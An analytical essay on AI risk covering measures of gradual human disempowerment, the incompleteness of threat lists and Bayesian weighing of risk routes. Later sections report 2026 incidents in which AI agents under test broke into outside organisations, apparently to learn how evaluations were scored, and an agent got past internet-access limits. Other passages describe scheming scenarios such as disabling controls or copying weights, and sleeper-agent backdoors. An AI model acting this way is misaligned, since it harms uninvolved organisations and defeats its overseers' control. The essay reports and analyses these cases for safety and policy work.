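| Share of widely consumed content made by people | AI taking over the making of culture | A few big hits; creators hiding their use of AI |
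| Complexity of legislation | Laws that people can no longer follow | New subjects to regulate; ordinary political compromise |

National accounts divide income mainly between workers' pay and owners' returns. Income from an AI system counts as profit for its owner, mixed in with the owner's other profits, so Kulveit and colleagues want AI to have its own category. But even a perfect count could greatly understate how much human work AI has replaced, because GDP values work at its price. Suppose translators handle 1,000 documents a year at $100 each, and AI then takes over 900 of them at $1 each. AI now does 90% of the work but accounts for only $900 of the $10,900 that customers spend, or about 8%.

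For corporate decisions, the nearest evidence is what companies report using AI for. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of the bank's programme for small businesses. Among AI users, the share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. Overall AI use also rose, from 56% to 86%, so the share of all surveyed businesses using AI for these tasks rose from about 10% to 36%. Alumni of a bank's programme aren't typical business owners, and someone who asks a chatbot about next year's budget may still make every decision. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision, which payment records might show more directly.

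To measure the human share of culture, someone would have to find out who made each popular song or article, and many are now made by people and AI together. That share could also stay high while people lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect human creators to cater increasingly to the tastes of AI systems, as they already do to recommendation algorithms.

Legislation is the easiest of the four to measure. Governments publish their laws, so a program can count the words and cross-references in decades of them. But complexity is only a proxy for whether people can understand the law, and AI might write short, clear laws that nobody asked for. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. This is closer to measuring human influence itself, and researchers could approximate it by comparing opinion polls with the laws that pass.

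### How many firms use AI

The most regular measurement of AI's spread through the US economy comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The software developer Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once in twelve weeks. In early November 2025, 17.3% of employers said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. By 4 October 2026 the figure was 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

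The measured rate of AI use depends heavily on whom one counts. Across the six surveys to early October, an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the start of the year, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025. Rates also differ by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail.

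A change in a survey's wording can be mistaken for a change in what it measures. Until November 2025 the survey asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes that September. The bureau then asked about use in any business function, and by February about 30% said yes. The new question probably caused much of that increase. In October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again because of an executive order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note that people formerly called it AI. Willison wondered whether this would affect the answers, but the first two surveys with the new wording gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so there is no obvious effect so far.

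The survey also gives a little advance warning because it asks firms about their plans. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and adoption in June matched those plans, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). Firms next expected adoption to be just over 20% in the first half of 2026, and the late-June survey recorded 21.7%. Two correct forecasts are a short record, but six months' notice would be useful if the survey measured something closer to the harm.

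A slow loss of human influence does not yet show up in any indicator. In a yes-or-no count of businesses using AI, a shop that used a chatbot once in two weeks counts the same as a company that replaced a whole department with AI. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 18% of the businesses using AI had fully integrated it into their core operations.

### Jobs, pay and an objection from economics

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence because employers and governments stop needing them. Jobs and pay are therefore more direct indicators of the harm than AI adoption is. So far, owners report few job losses. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of those using AI said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut staff because of it and 5% had added positions. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary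 of the Census working paper, similarly reports that 66% of firms using AI mainly supplemented workers' tasks and 2% cut jobs.

Such answers can miss jobs that firms never advertise. An owner who doesn't replace two people when they retire may truthfully report no cuts. Young workers would notice first, because a company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Researchers can look for this by comparing employment among young people in jobs that AI can partly do and in other jobs.

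Remote work could produce the same gap. People can also do many of the jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer support, from home. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so firms with remote teams may prefer experienced staff whether or not they use AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare jobs that are equally suited to home working but differ in how much of the work AI can do. If the gap disappears in that comparison, remote work is the better explanation.

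Labour's share of income does not depend on what owners choose to report. Because it has stayed so stable in the US for over a century, a large and lasting fall would be hard to dismiss. But trade, the market power of large companies and how statisticians count self-employed people's income also affect the figure, so a change of a point or two would be weak evidence about AI.

Wages could be a misleading indicator. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over all tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. While a job still has steps that only people can do, cheap AI for the other steps can make the human steps more valuable. Once few such steps remain, people have to compete with AI on price. Anyone watching for falling wages would therefore be reassured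 for much of the process.

The most familiar economic objection to the whole argument is comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at every job, its owners will use it where it earns most and leave other work to people, as long as computing power is scarce. Suppose an hour of computing can produce design work worth $200, or as much bookkeeping as a person does in two hours. Using it for bookkeeping would then mean giving up $100 of design work for each hour of human work replaced. A bookkeeper who charges $30 an hour costs less than that, and so would keep the work.

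The objection is sound, but it guarantees only that people will have work, not that they will earn a living wage. If computing becomes so plentiful that an hour of it costs $2, a bookkeeper can charge no more than $1 an hour for the same work. The outcome then depends on how quickly the price of computing falls compared with the value of its best remaining uses. Economists also disagree. Kulveit and colleagues cite Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered whether competition from AI could make basic necessities unaffordable for people.

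### A million and a half conversations

Statistics on firms are weak evidence of whether individuals still make their own decisions. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, studies this directly. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, while Douglas and Duvenaud had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using AI models to rate the conversations and summarise patterns without revealing private details.

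The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A chat rarely reveals what someone truly values, so they mostly rated the potential for each problem, from none to severe:

- Reality distortion potential is severe if the AI confirms a delusion, for example about a government plot against the user.
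- Value judgement distortion potential is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI.
- Action distortion potential is severe if the user hands over many personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner and when to send it.

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of these, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% the user had taken an action that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

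The rates varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

The researchers looked for a trend in a second sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it remained below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was a change in the models, in the users, or only in the kind of user who leaves a rating.

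Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, including when they had adopted a distorted belief. The approval rate was well below average when they had made value judgements or taken actions that didn't reflect their own values, and they often regretted these. Customer satisfaction would therefore be a poor warning indicator, because people who don't know they've been misled have no reason to complain.

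The figures are less precise than they look. Over 95% of the AI ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater that marked every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". The study also counted conversations, not people. If 1,000 people each had 1,000 conversations, a rate of 0.076% would give 760 severe ones, which could come from 760 people or from one person.

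The low rates are also weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, which the researchers describe as a more permanent and structural problem that could occur with or without the kind they measured. A programmer who lets Claude write all the code, likes the results and keeps a clear view of reality would be rated "none" on every scale. If the programmer's employer then needs half as many programmers, those who leave lose some of their influence over the company. Programming had the least distortion of any topic in the study, and people already delegate a great deal of paid programming work.

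### When does help become a loss of influence?

Delegation is often good for people. The same study gives the example of somebody who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and so has lost a skill but can still go where they want. Deferring to a doctor can also be sensible, even though it gives the doctor power over the patient. But a person who cares about a forest might ask an AI to write an objection to its clearance, then submit a text that doesn't express their view. Although they could have written the objection themselves, submitting that text didn't serve their values.

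Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful assistance from displacement as an open research question. The usual data can't distinguish them. For example, loan officers at two banks might both accept 95% of an AI system's recommendations. At one bank, officers read each file and reject the bad recommendations, while at the other they accept almost every recommendation and reject a few at random. Both banks would give the same answers in a survey about AI use, and both could truthfully say that a person makes every decision.

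An auditor could tell the two banks apart by planting ten bad recommendations among the real ones. The officers at the first bank might catch nine and those at the second only one. But this would test only whether officers notice errors under the existing rules, not whether they could change those rules, for instance by deciding that the bank should lend more to new businesses. The ability to change the rules is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by influence.

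There is also no agreed level of AI decision-making, or of labour's share of income, at which people have lost too much influence, whereas a developer testing a model can say in advance what score will trigger safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues list the points at which influence becomes "critically compromised" as an open question. Without such a level, governments can watch these numbers change for years without reaching a point at which they have agreed to act.

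### Would people resist?

All these measurements follow the spread of AI or its effects on people. They leave out what people do in response. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the same objection to Kulveit and colleagues and to Kasirzadeh. Feedback can reduce the danger as well as reinforce it. If replacing workers with AI makes people angry, they may organise, and companies may then replace fewer workers.

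Such conflict has happened many times before. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on AI, and other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt training data. Jedlička points out that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also imagines people whose jobs depend on the AI industry defending it.

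People may act against AI because of what they expect it to do, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations are strong enough to redirect AI's development. This would complicate any warning indicator, because if a published figure alarmed people into passing laws that prevented the harm, the warning would look much like a false alarm.

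Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because countries have different institutions. He suggests that the European Union may absorb job losses better than the United States because it protects workers more strongly, and that China's government could restrict AI directly.

His examples show that people resist new technology, but not that the resistance succeeds. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived direct impact, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that the gradual scenarios could unfold much as described for a long time before an upheaval interrupted them.

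Kulveit and colleagues already partly answer this in their paper, arguing that using one institution to correct another can shift the burden. For example, angry voters who win a tax on AI companies come to depend on the state that distributes the money. The argument is persuasive for reforms of this kind, but it doesn't show that every correction creates an equally dangerous dependence, and it barely addresses open revolt. For revolt, the paper relies on a forecast that states with AI-equipped police could predict and suppress unrest.

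The two positions may describe different stages of the same process. Let *L* be the influence people have lost, from 0 to 100. AI adoption adds *p* points a year, and resistance takes some away. Resistance grows with people's grievances, so it rises with *L*, but it also depends on the leverage they have left, which falls as *L* rises. A simple version with invented numbers is

change in *L* per year = *p* − 0.25 × *L* × (1 − *L*/100).

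If *p* is 5, the loss starts at zero and settles at about 28, much as Jedlička would expect. But if a war or an economic crisis pushed it above about 72, resistance would be too weak to stop it rising to 100. If *p* is 7, the loss never settles. It grows by 7 points in the first year, slows to less than 1 point a year when it reaches 50, and then speeds up again. An observer who saw the slowdown could easily conclude that resistance had stopped the loss.

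### What the next few years could show

Changes in people's bargaining power where AI spreads fastest would be a better test than growth in the number of firms using AI, which both sides expect. Kulveit and colleagues' account would gain support if labour's share of income fell most in the industries that adopted AI earliest, after allowing for trade and remote work, and if strikes in those industries stopped winning concessions. It would also gain support if governments limited AI and then relaxed the limits as less cautious countries pulled ahead.

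Jedlička's view would gain support if organised opposition won rules that lasted for years and changed what companies deployed, particularly if the companies and countries subject to those rules stayed competitive. Lasting differences between Europe, the United States and China in how much work people hand to AI would also support his view. Protests alone would not, because Kulveit and colleagues can accept that people will protest and still expect the protesters to lose.

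A few years of steady pay and employment would be harder to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns AI that can compete with people at nearly all mental work, so steady statistics before that point are weak evidence against their argument. Software development may give an earlier answer, because programmers already hand so much of their work to AI. If, for years after AI can do most routine programming, programmers keep their pay and their say in what their companies build, that would be evidence that people can delegate a great deal without losing influence.

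## Can the routes to harm be listed in advance?

People can only choose indicators for routes to harm that somebody has thought of. Developers test for hacking because security experts described AI-assisted attacks, and economists would watch labour's share of income because Kulveit and colleagues described how people lose influence when nobody needs their work. If analysts had a complete list of routes, they could attach an indicator to each one, and if none of them showed a warning, that would be strong evidence of safety.

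Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that any developer has such a list. Two of the assumptions they want developers to justify are about routes to harm: that the evaluators considered every relevant threat, and that a model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous one.

They think developers might be able to justify both assumptions for human misuse, at least in principle. Evaluators need to find only the routes that a human attacker would find. They can also give themselves advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, while attackers get only monitored access to the public version. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), the same two researchers explain that these advantages are fragile. Attackers who have the model's weights are on nearly equal terms with evaluators. Evaluators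 also can't tell what a state's specialists can do, because governments keep that secret.

When an AI system acts on its own, evaluators have no human attacker to compare it with, so they would have to anticipate whatever routes the system might find, including ones that wouldn't occur to a person. For example, a language model that had also trained on genomic data might identify a biological danger that specialists had missed. A system might also do a dangerous task so differently from a human that it didn't need the skill being tested. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to justify the assumptions this requires, especially for future models, whose abilities evaluators would also have to predict.

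Barnett and Thiergart propose that outside experts review the developer's reasons for its assumptions. Development would stop if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the reasons were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". Barnett and Thiergart would still run evaluations where nobody can justify the assumptions, but they wouldn't let a developer use the results to claim that a system is safe.

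If nobody knows how to justify the assumptions for autonomous AI, a regulator that applied this rule strictly would have to stop work on the most capable systems now. Barnett and Thiergart would accept that result. Anyone who rejects it has to explain how a developer can act responsibly with a list that probably has gaps. Engineers in older industries have spent decades on that problem.

### Working backwards and forwards

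Engineers often begin with a fault tree. They write the harm at the top, ask what could directly cause it, and then ask what could lead to each of those causes. They join causes with "or" if any one of them is enough, and with "and" if all of them are required. They stop when they reach events simple enough to test or estimate.

According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. This method estimates how likely and how damaging different chains of events are. NASA had chosen to rely on qualitative methods, but began to use fault trees and probabilities more after it lost the space shuttle Challenger.

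A small fault tree for the regional blackout could have three routes. All three include a step, *S*, in which the group uses its access to the operator's network to shut down the grid.

| Route | What has to happen before *S* |
|---|---|
| Software flaw | The model finds a flaw (*F*), and the flaw is in a system the group can reach (*R*) |
| Stolen password | The model writes a convincing message (*M*), and an engineer gives away a password (*P*) |
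| Insider | An employee turns against the operator (*I*), and the model helps them move through the network (*L*) |

In symbols, the tree is

blackout = *S* and [(*F* and *R*) or (*M* and *P*) or (*I* and *L*)].

The smallest combinations that cause the blackout are {*S*, *F*, *R*}, {*S*, *M*, *P*} and {*S*, *I*, *L*}. Engineers call these minimal cut sets, because removing any event from one of them leaves a combination that no longer causes the harm. A bottleneck is an event that appears in every minimal cut set. Flaw-finding appears in only one of the three, so it isn't a bottleneck. *S* appears in all of them, so a developer that could use only one indicator should test whether its model can help people operate grid equipment.

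Suppose a colleague points out that the group could forge an order from the regulator and have the operator's own staff shut down the grid. This route doesn't need access to the network, so it adds a set without *S*. *S* is no longer a bottleneck, although nothing about *S* has changed. Whether a step is a bottleneck therefore depends on the whole list, and careful study of the existing branches can't confirm it. A newly discovered route can show that a supposed bottleneck isn't one, but it can't turn an ordinary step into a bottleneck.

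An event tree works forwards from something that has gone wrong to its possible consequences. The analyst might start with the engineer giving away a password, then ask whether the login requires a second device, whether anyone notices the intruder, and whether staff can restore the power by hand. Three yes-or-no questions give up to eight endings, from no damage to a long blackout. Working forwards can reveal harms that the analyst wasn't looking for, such as the theft of customers' records, while working backwards can reveal causes. Neither method can reveal a cause or consequence that nobody involved in the analysis can think of.

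### Lists made for AI

Fault trees usually describe how equipment and people fail. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a graph of the capabilities an AI system would need for scheming, which means secretly and strategically pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Arrows on the graph show how the capabilities depend on one another. Evaluators design and run tasks that test these capabilities, turn the results into a probability that the model has each one, and combine the probabilities into an estimate for the dangerous capability at the top.

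Balesni and colleagues note that evaluators rarely draw this graph explicitly. Without one, an outsider has no list to check for gaps. The graph would need to contain every capability that could let the system cause harm, and the tests would need to cover them all. Evaluators can skip some tests if they can show that a system that fails the existing ones would also fail those. But they can't easily show this for capabilities that nobody has thought to include. Balesni and colleagues recommend investing heavily in threat modelling, consulting varied experts and updating the graph, but concede that "there is no agreed upon procedure to ensure completeness".

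They also give an example of a route that bypasses a capability that looks essential. A developer might argue that its model can't do harm by scheming because it can't work out that scheming would serve its goals. But a malicious person or another AI system could train the model to plant weaknesses in important software, and the model could then carry out a plan it couldn't have devised itself. Researchers have already trained a model to act as a "sleeper agent", which behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger.

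Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, begin by accepting that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They explain that the nuclear industry's methods don't transfer directly because a neural network can't be divided into parts the way a power system can. Engineers can estimate how often each generator, transformer and breaker fails, then combine the numbers. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers didn't anticipate, for instance by meeting its objective in an unintended way.

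Wisakanto and colleagues propose sampling possible harms systematically. An assessor works through four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society or nature it could affect. Each category has several levels of detail. The upper levels are meant to cover everything broadly, while the lower ones contain examples that each assessor has to extend. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest borrowing from existing catalogues. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that hackers use, includes phishing, which could prompt an assessor to add AI-written personal messages. An analyst who had started from flaw-finding could discover the stolen-password route this way.

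The assessor then takes one characteristic at a time, imagines it at the highest plausible level for that system, holds the others fixed, and asks what new harms become possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this "bottleneck analysis", where the bottleneck is the characteristic under study, not a step that every route needs. The procedure is practical for single characteristics but much less so for combinations, since a list of 50 characteristics has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues examine how characteristics interact, but any real assessment will have to choose which combinations to look at.

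They cover many routes in less depth because they think a rough answer about an important risk is often more useful than a precise answer about a less important one. This is probably the right choice for warning indicators, at least at first, since analysts can study a route more closely later if they know it exists.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces pathways for six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Chin included the first three because developers typically test for them, and the other three because they differ in kind and more people now regard them as credible threats. All six are already common subjects in the literature, so this selection could not have included a danger that nobody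 discusses.

Each pathway leads from a hazard to an event and then to a consequence. In the weapons case, a model has the relevant capabilities, somebody releases a weapon, and people die. Chin made capabilities the hazard where possible, partly to match what developers test, and acknowledges that the choice is somewhat subjective. Pathways that begin with a dangerous model leave out some other routes to the same harm, such as a group combining a weaker model with specialist software.

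Chin also classifies risks along seven dimensions, which could help analysts find gaps. These include whether anyone intended the harm, whether the AI succeeded or failed at its task, whether humans or AI caused the harm, and whether one agent or several were involved. Six dimensions have two values and one has three, giving 192 possible combinations. The weapons risk falls under just one of them. An analyst could try to think of a plausible route for each empty combination. Many would stay empty, and a combination such as "unintended, competent, several AI agents" is still too general to monitor, but it would lead the analyst to ask a question that the usual list of topics might not prompt.

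### How people judge an incomplete list

A list with gaps would do less harm if its readers allowed for the gaps. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people do this in *Fault Trees*. Their tree of reasons why a car might fail to start had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 cases in which a car wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

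Other participants saw the same tree with three of the named branches missing. The missing causes then belonged under "other problems", so this group's figure for that branch should have been higher than the full-tree group's by the number of cases the full-tree group assigned to the three missing branches.

| Participants | Branches removed | "Other problems" if people had allowed for the gap | Their actual estimate |
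|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47 | 14 |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61 | 23 |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 44 | 22 |

*Average number of cases out of 100, rounded.*

The students hardly noticed that a dead battery was missing from the list. Experienced mechanics did better, but their estimate was still only half of what it should have been. A cause also seemed more important when the researchers split it into two branches. An AI developer that divides its favourite route into many detailed steps and puts everything else under "other" could overrate that route and overlook what is missing from the list.

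If an analyst misjudged a list of attack routes as badly as the first group of students did, they would think the listed routes accounted for 86% of the risk when they actually accounted for 53%. The analyst would then be far too reassured when indicators on those routes showed no warning.

The experiments compared two sets of estimates with each other, not with records of real breakdowns, so they don't show that people who saw the full tree were right. People who build a list over several months may also notice gaps that somebody handed a finished diagram would miss. But cars are a favourable case for expertise, because the mechanics had seen many cars fail to start, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

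Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people underestimate the "other" branch. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which causes belong under which heading, or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Each reason would call for a different remedy. If the problem is memory, analysts could write down their own routes before reading the official list. If it is confusion, they could define the headings more clearly. If it is trust, the people who publish a threat model should state what they left out.

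Two teams working separately could also estimate how much they have both missed. Biologists use the same idea to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose one team lists 12 routes and another lists 10, and 8 routes appear on both lists. The estimated total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together, the teams have found 14 different routes, so about one is missing. If only 4 routes appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, of which the teams would have found 18.

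The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every route is equally easy to find. But threat modellers read the same papers and think first of the same obvious attacks, so their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate of the total number of routes will be too low. A small overlap is therefore good evidence that routes are missing, but a large one does little to show that the lists are complete.

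### How nuclear regulators deal with what is missing

Nuclear regulators make decisions without a complete list of the routes to harm. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a procedure for handling uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). It separates doubts about the numbers in a model, such as how often a valve sticks, from doubts about how to represent a process, such as how a pump seal behaves when it overheats. It uses "completeness uncertainty" for whatever the model leaves out.

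An early draft from the NRC gives two examples of what a model might leave out: a phenomenon that nobody has recognised, and a factor that people know about but have no agreed way to include. AI risk has both, and gradual disempowerment is an example of the second. It is a recognised route to harm, but researchers have no agreed measure of how much influence people have lost, so an analyst may leave it out of a calculation while knowing that it belongs there.

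The procedure begins with a particular decision. In an invented example, a plant's owner wants to inspect a pump less often, and the plant's risk model leaves out earthquakes. Analysts first ask whether the omission could affect the decision. If the pump has no role after an earthquake, the omission can't affect it, and they can stop there. If it might, they roughly estimate how much. When the effect could be significant, the owner can add earthquakes to the model, ask for a smaller change, compensate for the extra risk, or monitor how the pump performs.

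This works for known omissions. Nobody can estimate the effect of a phenomenon that no one has recognised, so Drouin and colleagues also call for monitoring, feedback and corrective action after the decision. Alongside calculated risk, the NRC keeps its older policy of "defence in depth", which means having several barriers so that no single failure causes a disaster. A second barrier can help even when the first fails for a reason nobody predicted.

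AI developers could copy the practice of starting from a particular decision. To decide whether a model is safe in general, a developer would have to list everything anyone might ever do with it. The list is much shorter if the developer is deciding whether to give the model to 50 security firms for three months and keep a record of what they do, and it can withdraw access if something unexpected happens. The list has to be more complete when the developer can undo less, and most complete when it publishes the weights, because no corrective action is possible afterwards.

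Other parts of the procedure transfer less well. Some engineers add a margin for unrecognised risks, using decades of records from spaceflight, reactors and aircraft to judge its size. AI developers have no such record of catastrophes. Attackers also look for gaps in the safety analysis, and an AI system might too, whereas a reactor doesn't. A capable opponent could choose a route because everyone else has ignored it, even one that would seem too obscure to matter in a power station.

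### When the tests themselves cause harm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, the outside evaluator, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had joined the attack. Their main purpose seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Later that month Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

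These break-ins were far less serious than a regional blackout, but they happened while the developers were still testing, so a threat model that started at a model's release would have missed them.

At least two years earlier, researchers had warned that AI systems could cause harm before release. Balesni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that scheming could lead to unacceptable outcomes before the public had access to a system, and that safety arguments should cover training, evaluation and use inside the company. In one of their seven scenarios, an AI system working for its developer disables the controls on it or copies its own weights to servers it controls. Barnett and Thiergart warned that training a powerful misaligned model, or using it internally, could lead to a loss of control. Balesni and colleagues also cite an early sign from OpenAI, which reported that its o1-preview model, during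 tests of its hacking ability, reached its objective in an unintended way that resembled seeking power.

None of the seven scenarios describes agents attacking an uninvolved company during a test. All seven concern AI systems that hide their goals from their developers, while METR's account suggests a more ordinary motive, since the agents seem to have wanted to know how the test was scored. Whether the list covered the July attack therefore depends on how broadly one reads it. It included an AI system causing harm before release, but not agents breaking into another company to find out how a test is scored.

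Analysts can always make a list look more complete by writing broader entries. The entry "an AI system does something harmful" covers everything, but nobody can design a test or a safeguard for it. Specific entries are far more useful, but a list of them is far more likely to leave something out. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this tradeoff when they aim for full coverage only at the upper levels of their taxonomy. A developer that claims to have considered every threat should therefore also say at what level of detail it did so.

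Capability thresholds had given some warning. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so it knew months before the attack that its models might be dangerously good at hacking. But it had promised to have safeguards for that level in place only by release, and in July it was still testing the agents. It had promised to halt development only at the "Critical" level, and it first warned about that level in August, after the attack. Anthropic's thresholds for weapons and for the pace of AI research did not measure hacking ability.

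The agents in the attack needed the hacking skill that developers were already measuring, so it wasn't strictly a different route to harm. The problem was that the main response came too late in the model's life. A developer can correct this by applying safeguards during testing and training as well as at release.

The incidents also exposed a problem that more ability tests won't solve, because a hacking score measures whether a model can break into a system, not whether it will do so unasked. Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that evaluators had no reliable way to measure such tendencies. Staged situations can prove that a model is capable of misbehaving, but good behaviour in them is weak evidence of how it will act elsewhere, since the model may recognise the test.

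### Does an incomplete list still help?

Defenders of threat lists can accept all of this and reply that closing the stolen-password route makes a blackout less likely, whether or not the analyst has also thought of the forged order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar distinction. Blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that pathway, but analysts have to examine the alternatives before they claim anything about the total risk. Barnett and Thiergart agree that evaluations are useful without a complete list, but they disagree with many developers about whether to keep building more capable systems in the meantime.

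The defenders can add that lists improve. After a near miss, analysts add the route they overlooked, look for others like it, and change their safeguards. This is the nuclear regulators' process of monitoring, feedback and corrective action, and it began to happen in AI in 2026. Harm during testing had been a scenario in research papers, but it led Anthropic to halt external cyber evaluations and pause some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

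The revision didn't prevent another incident. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other uses of its most capable models that involved tools. Pausing all these activities is better than pausing only the type of test that went wrong in July, because the next incident is unlikely to be an exact repeat.

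Developers also can't learn from near misses unless someone notices them. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on July 16, and OpenAI didn't conclude until July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible. Anthropic's incidents went back to April, but it didn't disclose them until the end of July. New models can arrive every few months, so a delay that long may mean that developers are correcting their list of routes to harm for one model while they test the next.

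The defenders' reply is most convincing for cyberattacks, because small break-ins are common and organisations usually survive them. It is weaker for an engineered epidemic, where the first clear sign of an overlooked route might be the outbreak itself. It is weaker still for a gradual loss of human influence, which may never produce a distinct near miss to investigate. Barnett and Thiergart's demand to justify the list before going further is strongest for these last two harms, because people may not get a chance to correct the list.

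## How should competing routes be weighed?

After listing the routes, a developer still has to estimate how much of the risk lies on each one. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so analysts have to start from a judgement and revise it when evidence arrives. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, gives the size of the revision.

### Updating on a silent reading

Suppose an analyst assumes that an AI catastrophe will happen. Before seeing any test results, the analyst assigns a probability of 60% to the route through the monitored capability, 25% to a weaker model with powerful tools, and 15% to gradual disempowerment (all figures in this example are invented). The developer then tests its models, and the indicator gives no warning.

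The analyst now judges how likely that silence was under each route. If the catastrophe will come through the monitored capability, a good test should usually have given an alarm, so silence has a probability of only 0.1. The analyst chooses 0.5 for the tool route, because the test covers only part of the danger, and 0.9 for disempowerment, because the test doesn't measure it. To get the new weights, the analyst multiplies each weight by its probability and divides each result by their total.

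| Route | Weight before | Probability of a silent reading | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored capability | 60% | 0.1 | 0.060 | 19% |
| Tool-augmented system | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 39% |
| Disempowerment | 15% | 0.9 | 0.135 | 42% |

*The products add up to 0.320.*

Disempowerment has gone from the least likely route to the most likely one, but the danger from it has hardly changed, because the weights are each route's probability on the assumption that a catastrophe happens. Suppose the chance of any catastrophe was 5% before the test, and silence had a probability of 0.9 if no catastrophe was coming. The total risk then falls to about 1.8%. The risk from the monitored capability drops from 3 percentage points to about 0.3, while the risk from disempowerment stays close to 0.8. Bayes' theorem shows how far silence lowers the total risk, as the formula 1 − *w*·*s* did,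 and also how the remaining risk divides between routes.

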